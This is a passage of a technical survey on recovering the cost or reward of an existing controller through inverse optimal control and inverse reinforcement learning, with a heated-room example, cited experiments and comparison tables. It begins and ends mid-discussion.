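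Keshavarz and colleagues tested the method on a predictive controller for a random linear system with ten states and four inputs, each limited to between −0.1 and 0.1. They supplied the cost of each step and fitted only a quadratic function for the cost of all later steps, using the first 100 steps of a run. A one-step planner with the fitted function then averaged a cost of 173.4 over 1,000 steps, against 173.0 for the original controller. This is good evidence that a short plan can replace a long one, but weaker evidence that the method can recover priorities, because the fitted function corresponds to the room's P and the experimenters already knew the weights on state and effort.

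### The suboptimality loss

Another way to score a candidate cost is to ask how much the controller would have overpaid if that cost were the true one. The suboptimality loss of an observation is

F(x, u_observed) − min F(x, u)

where F is the candidate cost and the minimum runs over all actions within the limits. At x = −1, a candidate with q = 50 would prefer 3 kW, at a cost of 27.0. The observed 2 kW has a cost of 28.5 under the same candidate, so the loss is 1.5. At q = 28.57 it is zero.

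For the saturated reading, the loss is zero for every q ≥ 15.4, because 6 kW is the best permitted action at each of those values. This inequality follows from the definition of the loss, without an explicit multiplier.

The loss is convex when the cost is linear in its unknown weights. For any one action, F is a straight line in q. Taking the lowest of these lines at each q gives a curve that bends downwards, and subtracting that curve from another straight line gives one that bends upwards. The squared gap between the observed and predicted actions is a more obvious measure, but it is not convex. As q grows, the one-step planner's heating at x = −1 rises until it reaches the 6 kW limit at q = 200. Above that, the squared gap stays at 16, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow.

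Akhtar, Sharifi Kolarijani and Mohajerin Esfahani (2022), in *Learning for Control*, used this loss to imitate MPC. Their family of costs contains squares and products of the inputs, plus products of the inputs with a signal made up of the state, the target and the gap between them. It leaves out terms in the signal alone, which cannot affect the choice of action. They replaced the inner minimisation with its dual, an equivalent problem in the multipliers, which turned the fit into a semidefinite program. The method requires the input limits, but not the MPC's weights or a model of the system.

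With this family, the analyst needs no model, but would recover u² + 4xu from the room's unsaturated readings. This differs from (u + 2x)² only by 4x², a term that no action affects, so it is again the trivial cost that restates the policy, now with the heater's limit added. To recover the trade-off between comfort and effort, the analyst would have to include x_next in the family, and would therefore need a model of the dynamics.

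The method imitated the MPC well in a case study of a laboratory helicopter with one degree of freedom, where the MPC planned 75 steps ahead. In simulation, the difference between the learner's and the MPC's inputs fell to almost 10⁻⁴ within 10 seconds and to 10⁻⁵ after about 100. A regression that also received the true cost values took about 120 seconds to reach 10⁻⁴. When Akhtar and colleagues switched off the MPC's corrections after 50 seconds, the error rose only slightly. On the real helicopter, the learned controller sometimes followed the target more closely than the MPC did. It computed each action in 0.12 milliseconds, about 14 times as fast as the MPC, which took 1.69.

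A single quadratic function will not always be enough, because it fits the true cost of an MPC's first action exactly only when there are no limits. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and linear limits, the true cost is piecewise quadratic, with one piece for each combination of limits that the plan reaches. Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization*, point out that the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the horizon. The helicopter result suggests that the quadratic approximation can be good in practice, but a system that spends most of its time at several limits at once would be a harder test.

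### Noise near a limit

Both losses depend on whether a reading is at the limit, and a meter rarely shows exactly 6.0 kW. Suppose it logs the saturated reading as 5.9 kW. The heater then seems to have had 0.1 kW to spare, so versions of the KKT method that impose complementary slackness exactly force λ₂ to be zero, and the inequality becomes an equation again. The least-squares fit to the two readings gives q = 15.5, just over half the true value of 28.57.

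When the meter logs 5.9 kW, the version that only penalises the slackness product gives q = 25.4, which is better than the 19.4 from the suboptimality loss. When the meter logs 6.1 kW, the suboptimality loss gives 40.2, because an action beyond the 6 kW limit can have a lower cost than the best permitted one and make the loss negative. Clipping the log at 6 kW corrects the 6.1 kW reading but leaves the 5.9 kW reading unchanged.

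Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) show in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* that the strict version of the KKT method in effect ignores every limit when the noise is continuous, because a logged value then has zero chance of lying exactly on a limit. They replace each limit with a penalty for exceeding it, whose weight takes over the role of the multiplier, and prove that this leaves the estimate unchanged when the data are perfect. When the data are noisy, they average the penalty over the possible measurement errors. This rounds off the penalty's sharp corner at the limit, so a reading just inside the limit counts as partly at it. The noise level determines the amount of rounding, so no tuning is needed.

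They compared the methods in simulation, with ten noisy recordings per trial and noise of 5 percent of the average input. For an inverted pendulum with true weights of 10, 5 and 7, the root-mean-square error in the recovered weights was 8.60 with the strict method and 0.86 with the smoothed penalty. For a simple car model, the errors were 373 and 0.25. Treating readings beyond the limit as if they were on it worked slightly better than the smoothed penalty for a mass on a spring, but it hardly helped with the pendulum, where its error was 8.50. The smoothed penalty still worked when the assumed length of the car was wrong by up to 5 percent. It requires linear limits and a known noise level, which an engineer can usually get from the sensor's data sheet.

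All of this assumes that the analyst knows where the limits are. A heater's maximum power is on its nameplate, but a comfort bound may exist only in the controller's code. Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, start from a list of candidate limits and use the optimality conditions to identify the real ones while learning the cost. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) treats the position of each limit as another unknown in the KKT residual. The residual then contains products of unknown limits and unknown multipliers, so the fitting problem is no longer convex.

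### Only the first action of each plan

A predictive controller applies only the first step of each plan and discards the rest. Suppose the room's MPC plans five steps ahead with q = 10.57 and no final cost. If the room starts one degree too cold, the controller plans to add 1.84, 1.21, 0.73, 0.34 and 0 kW. It applies the 1.84 kW, takes a new reading and plans five steps again. The log therefore shows 1.84, 1.32, 0.94, 0.68 and 0.48 kW, a sequence that matches none of the individual plans.

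An inverse method that treats the log as one optimal plan will fit one cost to those five numbers together and get the weights wrong. Jin and colleagues model each recorded action as the start of a separate plan, which is how the data arise, and treat the rest of each plan as unknown. The unknown actions multiply the unknown weights in the optimality conditions, so the KKT fit is no longer convex. For linear dynamics without limits, the problem is easier because the first action has an explicit formula in terms of the weights. The analyst can adjust the weights by gradient steps until the formula matches the log.

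Their experiment used a system with two states, a controller that planned ten steps ahead, and only eight recorded state-action pairs. After recovering the cost, they shortened the horizon and predicted the controller's first action at 1,000 new states. The table gives the average errors.

| Method | Horizon 4 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4, noisy log | Horizon 2, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plan at each step | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
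| Whole log as one plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Direct fit of the feedback gain | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

The direct fit does badly because a copied gain stays the same when the horizon changes. Modelling the replanning halves the error when the log is exact, but 5 percent noise on the actions removes almost all of this advantage. The method also assumes that the analyst knows the horizon, and good predictions do not guarantee that the recovered weights are right.

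Nonlinear systems usually have no formula for the first action. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Model Predictive Control*, simulate the controller with candidate weights, compare the resulting run with the recorded one, and use the gradient of the mismatch to improve the weights. The gradient is difficult to compute because a weight affects each action in two ways. For example, when the one-step planner starts from x = −1 with q = 28.57, raising q by 1 directly raises the second action by 0.038 kW, because the planner now weights temperature more heavily. It also indirectly lowers that action by 0.011 kW, because the stronger first action has already warmed the room a little.

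Zhang, Duan and colleagues obtain the two effects by differentiating the optimality conditions once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the starting state. Each derivative defines an auxiliary control problem whose solution is the corresponding effect. In five simulated tasks and two with real mobile robots, their method outperformed inverse methods that treat the data as a single finite plan. The method in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) also learns an MPC's cost by differentiating through the controller's optimisation problem.

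*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) recovers a cost from recordings of the states the expert visited. It doesn't need the expert's actions or equations for the dynamics, but it does need a simulator that can restart from any state. The cost combines a small neural network that scores states with a fixed quadratic penalty on control.

At each time step, the algorithm samples many action sequences of length K, simulates each one, and gives exponentially more weight to those with a lower cost under the current network. An update to the network lowers the cost of the states the expert visited over the next K steps and raises the cost of the states in the heavily weighted samples. These two adjustments cancel when the states in those samples resemble the expert's. The algorithm then applies the first action of the weighted average sequence and moves on to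 the next state. K is a setting of the learning algorithm and need not equal the expert's planning horizon, if it has one.

The experts in Xu and colleagues' experiments were trained policies, so the experiments recovered costs from existing controllers. They computed a policy from each recovered cost and scored it by the true reward. Without noise, the policies earned between 86 and 106 percent of the expert's reward on five tasks. On a car-racing task with raw images as input, they earned 40 percent, while the best competing method earned 9 percent. The advantage was greater when noise disturbed the expert's actions. On a simulated hopping robot with high noise, the policy earned 96 percent of the expert's reward, compared with 43 percent for the same competing method.

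Transfer to new conditions was less reliable. When a cost learned without noise was re-optimised for a very noisy system, the hopping robot's score fell from 95 to 67 percent of the noise-free expert's reward, and a four-legged robot's fell from 86 to 15 percent. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the expert would also do worse in such noise. The paper also warns that planning over short stretches may tie the recovered cost to the optimiser that produced it.

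Performance depended heavily on K. With K = 5, the hopping robot's score improved quickly but stalled at about 1,100. With K = 20, it reached 3,072 and passed 3,000 in under a million simulated steps. With K = 100, the final score was only slightly higher, at 3,083, and passing 3,000 took more than ten times as many steps.

### What each method requires

| Method | Dynamics | Limits | Convex fit | Solving the forward problem |
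|---|---|---|---|---|
| KKT residual (Keshavarz and colleagues) | Known | Known | Yes | Never |
| Smoothed penalties (Rickenbach and colleagues) | Known, may be nonlinear | Known and linear | Yes | Never |
| Suboptimality loss (Akhtar and colleagues) | Not needed for imitation | Known and linear in the inputs | Yes | Never |
| First-action fit (Jin and colleagues) | Known and linear | None in the model | No | For every candidate, by formula |
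| Receding-horizon IRL (Xu and colleagues) | Simulator that can restart anywhere | Not modelled separately | No | At every time step, by sampling |

Methods are often slow because they solve the forward problem repeatedly. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, compared a residual method with three earlier ones that solve the forward problem for each new candidate cost. On random LQR problems, the earlier methods solved it between 28 and 129 times and took 68 to 280 seconds. The residual method took 4 seconds and recovered the weights almost exactly, while the errors of the others ranged from 0.07 to 0.70. But these were ideal conditions for a residual method, since the recordings were perfect and the systems had no limits.

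The comparison is less one-sided when the data are noisy. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2025) describes the nested methods as slow and the residual methods as fast but sensitive to noise. It rewrites the nested problem as a single optimisation, which is faster and gives equivalent results. This version covers models of human motion with equality constraints, so it does not apply directly to a heater with a maximum power.

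For a building with a known thermal model and known limits, it is probably sensible to start with a residual fit and then do one forward run with the recovered weights. The forward run exposes weights that imply clearly wrong behaviour even though the residual is small. In the example with the 5.9 kW reading, a planner with the faulty weight of 15.5 would add 1.2 kW when the temperature is one degree too low, whereas the logged value is 2 kW.

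## Recovering a reward by matching observed behaviour statistically

Residual methods differentiate both the cost and the dynamics, so they need equations for both. An analyst may have only a simulation program for the building, or a heat pump that nobody has described with equations. The analyst can instead measure the existing controller's average energy use and the average discomfort it causes over many runs, then search for a cost whose optimal policy has the same averages.

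### Matching feature averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s). They describe each policy π by its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature over a run, averaged over runs. Because the reward is linear in the features, with weights w, the policy's average total reward is w·μ(π). A new policy with the same feature expectations as the existing controller therefore earns the same average total reward under any weights, including the unknown true ones.

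The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most one, under which the existing controller outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within ε of the controller's, so the mixture's total reward is also within ε of the controller's. Running the mixture means drawing a policy at random at the start of each run and following it until the end.

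Abbeel and Ng also give an upper bound on the number of recorded runs needed to estimate the controller's averages. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, about 1,750 runs are enough for 95 percent confidence. The bound grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states, which helps in a building with thousands of possible temperature combinations. Step 4 takes the most computation because it solves a complete forward problem in every round.

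The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never find the true reward. Each round chooses the weights that best separate the controller from the policies found so far. As the gap closes, those weights depend increasingly on sampling error. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many rewards lead to policies with matching averages, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) instead adjusts the policy to match the features without optimising an explicit reward. That is enough for imitation, but it does not show an owner what the controller's priorities are.

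### The maximum-entropy model

Suppose a building controller picks one of three schedules each morning.

| Schedule | Energy | Discomfort | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| B | 8 | 2 | 70% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 10% |

The average day uses 8.2 units of energy and causes 2.0 units of discomfort. No single schedule matches these averages, so a matching policy has to mix schedules, and in larger problems many mixtures match. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the matching mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other matching mixture would favour some trajectories more than the averages justify.

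Let f(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ and f̃ the observed averages. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. With a multiplier w for the first constraint and ν for the second, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero when

−log P(τ) − 1 − w·f(τ) − ν = 0

which gives

P(τ) = exp(−w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(−w·f(τ))

The multipliers w are the cost weights, and each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.72. The sum Z, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one.

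Among the schedules, B is 3.5 times as frequent as A, so A's reward must be log 3.5 = 1.25 lower than B's. A uses two more units of energy than B and causes two fewer units of discomfort, which gives 2w_E − 2w_D = 1.25. B is also seven times as frequent as C, which gives 4w_D − 2w_E = log 7 = 1.95. Solving the two equations gives w_E = 2.23 for energy and w_D = 1.60 for discomfort.

A unit of energy therefore counts as much as 1.39 units of discomfort. The size of the weights matters too. Doubling both would raise the share of B from 70 to 91 percent, because larger weights describe a more consistent controller. By contrast, doubling both weights of an LQR cost does not change the optimal controller.

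With more trajectories the analyst can't solve for the weights by hand, but can find them by maximising the average log-probability of the recorded trajectories:

L(w) = −w·f̃ − log Z(w)

Its gradient is Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃, the model's feature averages minus the observed ones. Each iteration solves for the probabilities under the current weights, compares the two sets of averages, and raises the weight on any feature whose model average is higher than the observed one.

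With both weights at zero, the three schedules are equally likely. Average energy use is then 8.0, which is slightly too low, and average discomfort is 2.67, which is too high. If each update moves the weights by a tenth of the difference between the model's averages and the observed ones, the energy weight falls to −0.02 and the discomfort weight rises to 0.07. The averages become 8.31 and 2.19, both too high, so both weights rise in the next round. The energy and discomfort weights approach 2.23 and 1.60 after several hundred rounds. Most of those rounds are needed to find the weights' overall size, which affects the averages much less than their ratio does.

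The recovered weights also depend on which alternatives the analyst lists. Suppose a fourth schedule, with 7 units of energy and 4 of discomfort, was available but the controller never used it. The observed averages stay the same, but the weights become 2.66 and 2.09, and the model predicts the unused schedule on 14 percent of days. With four schedules, matching the averages no longer ensures that the model reproduces the individual choices.

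Listing every trajectory soon becomes impractical, since three choices a day for 30 days give about 200 trillion sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this with two passes through the states. A backward pass from the end adds up the exponentiated rewards ahead of each state, which gives the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to work out how often the model visits each state, which is enough to compute the gradient.

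The formula for P(τ) holds only when an action fully determines the next state, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the probability of the random outcomes. This is an approximation, and it can make luck look like preference. If one action always costs 2 and another costs either 0 or 4 with equal chance, their average costs are the same, but the approximation makes the second action 3.8 times as likely because exp(0) is much larger than exp(−4).

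According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy IRL, addresses this weakness. It averages over random outcomes before taking the exponential:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after action a, plus a bonus for the entropy of later choices. The two actions in the example are then equally likely. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) treats the fit as a two-level problem, in which an outer search adjusts the reward and an inner search computes this policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error guarantees for finite logs when the analyst first estimates the policy and then reconstructs a reward from it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses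 the 2008 likelihood.

### A controller that always chooses B

Ziebart and colleagues developed the model for human behaviour, which varies. Drivers, for example, do not always take the same route between two places, and the model uses that variation to estimate the feature weights. The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. The model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 percent for the route with the shortest expected travel time.

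Most installed controllers do not vary in this way. A thermostat or an MPC program gives the same output whenever its inputs and internal state are the same. If its log looks random, the log is usually missing an input, such as a frost forecast that makes the controller choose A.

Now let the schedule controller choose B every day. The model's probability of B is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(w_E − w_D)) + exp(−(4w_D − 2w_E)))

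Weights of 3 and 2 give the observed behaviour a probability of 79 percent. Weights of 15 and 10 raise it to 99.99 percent, and weights of 150 and 100 bring it even closer to 100 percent. No finite weights reach 100 percent, so the likelihood has no maximum and the weights grow for as long as the program runs.

The data do determine which directions of the weights work. B must be penalised less than both A and C, so the energy weight must be more than the discomfort weight but less than twice it. Every ratio between one and two fits the log equally well in the limit of large weights. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) covers the general case. When the observed average lies on the boundary of the possible averages, no finite maximum-likelihood weights exist, and the likelihood rises along a cone of directions. Here the possible averages form a triangle with corners A,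 B and C, and the log's average is at B.

A program will still return two weights. With small gradient steps, their ratio drifts towards 1.5, at which A and C have equal costs, whatever ratio the designer used. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, but then their size depends on the penalty. Subtracting 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights from L(w) gives weights of 4.35 and 2.97. A penalty ten times larger gives 1.71 and 1.22, which predict B on only 62 percent of days. Reporting the range of ratios would be more honest.

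A short log leaves some doubt about whether the controller always chooses B. A controller that chose B on all thirty days could still have a probability of choosing it as low as 0.905, at the 95 percent confidence level. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) constructs one-sided intervals for cases like this. These intervals give a lower limit on that probability but no upper limit.

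The same difficulty applies to the causal-entropy version. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that some optimal policy is deterministic without the entropy bonus, but the optimal policy is random with it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the bonus gives every action a nonzero probability, so the model can only approach a deterministic controller. A random policy also shows the strength of the preference for one action over another, whereas *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a deterministic policy shows only which action is best.

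Finely graded actions make up for much of this. In the heated room, the causal-entropy policy for a quadratic cost is the LQR law plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/(2(r + b²P)). For q = 10.57 and r = 1, the standard deviation is 0.62. If the logged actions had a tenth of that standard deviation around u = −2x, both recovered weights would be 100 times larger, but their ratio would still be 10.57. With no scatter, the weights grow without limit, but their ratio does not change. The actions of a controller that picks from a few schedules, or only switches a boiler on and off, reveal less about its reward.

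### Guided cost learning

For a robot arm or a whole building, Z runs over a continuum of trajectories and exact passes through the states are impossible. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from samples. If a sampling controller produces trajectory τ with probability density q(τ), then M samples give

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory, so a trajectory that it produces twice as often counts half as much each time. The cost c can now be a neural network that takes the raw state as input, instead of a weighted sum of features.

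The samples need to include low-cost trajectories, which contribute most to Z, and a random controller rarely produces them. The algorithm therefore improves the sampler along the way:

1. Run the current controller on the system and add its trajectories to a pool.
2. Change the cost network so that the recorded expert trajectories cost less and the pooled ones cost more, with each pooled trajectory weighted by exp(−c)/q.
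3. Improve the controller a little for the new cost, using linear models of the dynamics fitted to the latest runs and a calculation similar to LQR.
4. Repeat.

One small policy improvement replaces the complete forward solution that feature matching needs in every round.

A flexible network makes runaway costs more likely. Finn and colleagues found that, with small batches, the objective often became unbounded unless they added the expert's trajectories to the pool of samples. They also penalise costs that change abruptly along a trajectory and costs that rise as the task proceeds. The second penalty suits a task with an end, such as putting a plate in a rack, but makes little sense for a controller that runs continuously, such as a thermostat.

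On a real two-armed robot, the method used 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. After 90 trial runs, the robot placed a dish successfully every time, both with the controller from training and with a new one computed from the recovered cost. When pouring almonds, the controller from training succeeded 84.7 percent of the time, but re-optimising the recovered cost for new cup positions succeeded only 34 percent of the time. Finn and colleagues conclude that the costs for complex skills explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost, which is a poor result for someone who wants the objective of an existing controller.

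### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Estimates based on whole trajectories are noisy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with single steps instead. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

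D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

Here s′ is the next state, f is a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. Training alternates between the two parts:

1. Run the policy and record its steps.
2. Train f so that D is high for the expert's steps and low for the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).
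4. Improve the policy for this reward with any reinforcement learning method, then return to step 1.

The term −log π is the entropy bonus again, so step 4 solves the causal-entropy problem with f as the reward. The choice of schedule can be treated as a single step. If the controller chooses B with probability 0.7 and the policy still chooses at random, the best discriminator gives B a value of D = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.33), or 0.68. Once the policy also chooses B 70 percent of the time, D is 0.5 and f(B) = log 0.7. The gap between f(B) and f(A) is then 1.25, as in the maximum-entropy fit. For a controller that always chooses B, f(A) has to fall without limit.

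In longer problems, f converges to the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the optimal policy's choice, counting all later consequences. For a noisy version of the heated room's controller this is −1.29(u + 2x)² plus a constant. That is the trivial cost that restates the policy, and it would be useless in the small cabin. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

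f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward and depends only on the state. The shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) can account for the long-run consequences, which depend on the dynamics. Shaping terms make any recovered reward ambiguous because they never change the optimal policy. If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are sufficiently connected, g recovers that reward up to a constant. The room's cost includes heating effort, which is an action, so a state-only g could not represent it unless the analyst added metered energy use to the state.

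In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested whether the rewards transferred to changed systems, using policies they had trained on known rewards as the experts. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, only AIRL's state-only version consistently produced policies that reached the goal. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, against 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. A policy learned by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method that uses a discriminator but has no recoverable reward, scored −58.8.

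Leaving actions out of the reward can hurt performance on the original system. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9, while the version with actions scored 1,839.8, close to the expert's 1,811.2. But the version that imitates the expert best may be the wrong one to transfer to a changed system. In a small problem with random dynamics, the version with actions did barely better than chance after the dynamics changed.

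### Planning inside the training loop

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy network with a planner, in a method called MPAIL. Like the planner in Xu and colleagues' receding-horizon method, it samples and simulates action sequences. It scores them with the discriminator's reward plus a learned estimate of the reward beyond the planning horizon. Data from the resulting steps is used to train both the discriminator and this estimate. The method does not need the expert's actions, because the discriminator takes only pairs of successive states as input.

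In a simulated driving task where a trained policy served as the expert, MPAIL reached the best performance with fewer than half as many interactions as GAIL. AIRL failed to learn the task. Using four demonstrations, MPAIL also reached the goal from many more unfamiliar starting points than GAIL, even though the goal could be 15 times as far away as the planner's lookahead distance. MPAIL's model of the car was approximate and left out effects such as slipping.

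Han and colleagues then recorded one lap of a small real car, trained in simulation and tested the result on the car. MPAIL's average distance from the recorded path was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.56 for GAIL. Planning with GAIL's reward after training gave 0.37 metres, which suggests that the planner helps both during training and afterwards. On a simulated pole-balancing task where MPAIL had to learn its model, however, it did only about as well as AIRL.

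MPAIL's reward may be hard to interpret. It uses AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), but the discriminator D is an ordinary classifier without the π(a|s) term. If imitation were perfect, D would be 0.5 and the reward zero everywhere. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward trained only against the current policy converges to a meaningless constant. Their successor method, MPAIL2, instead trains the reward against all earlier runs. MPAIL2 also learns its own model of the system, which predicts a compressed version of the camera images.

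In under 40 minutes on a real robot arm, MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place an object, succeeding in 82 percent of trials. Behavioural cloning succeeded in 12 percent, even though it had the demonstrator's actions, and reinforcement learning with a supplied reward never succeeded. The real-robot experiments did not include AIRL because it needed too many trials in simulation. The 82 percent is for the best saved version of the controller; the last version succeeded in 68 percent. For pushing a block, the best version succeeded in 100 percent of trials and the last in 62 percent, so someone has to test the saved versions and choose one.

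MPAIL2 also learned to place the object in the opposite direction faster when it started from the networks trained on the first task. Its best success rate was 94 percent, compared with 53 percent when it started from scratch. But it reused every network, including the model of the system, and kept training on the new task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the recovered reward would work by itself.

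Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, find that rewards transfer unreliably to new combinations of dynamics and goals, and improve transfer by learning separate representations of the two. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which dynamics the expert should demonstrate in next. They prove a bound on the data needed to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics, and the bound's rate does not depend on how many systems are available to choose from. An engineer could follow this approach by connecting an MPC program to several simulated buildings and giving it the correct model of each. The approach would not work for the fixed law u = −2x, which stays the same in every building and so is not optimal in all of them.

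### Simulators, data and computation

| Method | Access to the system | Data | Computation in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Known dynamics, or a simulator | Enough runs to estimate the averages | A complete forward solution |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | All states and transitions | About 1,850 taxi trips | A backward and a forward pass through the states |
| Guided cost learning | Trial runs | 25–30 demonstrations and 75–130 trial runs per robot task | A cost update and a small policy improvement |
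| AIRL | Many trial runs, usually simulated | 50 demonstrations in the imitation tests | A discriminator update and a policy update |
| MPAIL | Trial runs, and a model that may be approximate or learned | One or four demonstrations in the driving tests, without actions | Planning at every step, then two network updates |
| MPAIL2 | Trial runs on the real system | Demonstrations without actions, under 40 minutes of training | Planning at every step, with a learned model |

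The main obstacle in a building is the number of trial runs, which can reach thousands for earlier IRL methods, according to Han and colleagues. If one run is a day of heating, a thousand runs take almost three years, and a half-trained policy controls the temperature during the early ones. A simulator avoids this. *HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used one to train AIRL on a predictive controller's decisions. Someone who already has a reliable thermal model and a short list of features probably gains little from a neural reward. If the controller chooses among only a few schedules, they can check directly which weights make its choices optimal, as with the three schedules, without training.

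## Why many rewards explain the same controller

Every method described so far returns a single reward, but many rewards usually fit a controller's log. Some of these rewards are interchangeable, while others produce the same behaviour only if the system does not change. Re-optimising the wrong one for a new building therefore gives a controller that does not serve the original objective.

### Two costs and two rooms

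In the heated room, where x_next = 0.9x + 0.1u, the law u = −2x minimises both of these costs:

- the trade-off cost, 10.57x² + u², which weighs discomfort against heating effort
- the trivial cost, (u + 2x)², which only restates the policy

A controller that minimises either cost does the same thing at every temperature, so no log from this room can separate them.

Suppose the owner then insulates the room, and the dynamics become x_next = 0.95x + 0.1u. For the trade-off cost, the LQR conditions give

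0.095K² + 0.203K − 1.004 = 0

and the optimal gain rises to 2.35, because each unit of heat now lasts longer. The trivial cost is zero whenever u = −2x, in this room or any other, so its optimal gain is still 2.00.

Choosing the wrong cost does little harm here. If the trade-off cost is correct, a gain of 2.00 gives a total cost of 33.3 when starting one degree from the setpoint, compared with 32.9 for the best gain. The harm is much greater in the small cabin, because re-optimising the trivial cost returns the copied law, which is unstable there.

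### Changes to a reward that leave the policy unchanged

The simplest way to change a reward without changing the best policy is to add a constant. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 10 to every policy's total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A constant does matter when a run can end early, because it gives the controller a reason to end the run sooner or prolong it. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking.

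A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) therefore treats finding one reward that explains the controller as trivial, and aims to recover the whole set of such rewards.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to the reward:

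R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, the potential added at each step is subtracted at the next, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the controller cannot influence the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies for any dynamics. In the room, the shaping term might subtract 5 from the reward for every unit by which the squared deviation grows and add 5 for every unit by which it shrinks. Without discounting, any policy that starts one degree off and settles at the setpoint then gains exactly 5 from shaping, whatever route it takes.

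Rewards can also differ in states that the controller never visits. A penalty of 1,000 for being ten degrees too cold doesn't change the policy if the room never gets that cold, but a bonus of 1,000 could, because letting the room get that cold might then earn more reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reward in such states can vary greatly, as long as it doesn't make entering them more attractive than what the controller already does.

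For linear systems, Zanon and Bemporad give a formula for changes to a quadratic cost that preserve the gain K. With one state, it amounts to adding

p₁(u + Kx)² + p₂(x_next² − x²)

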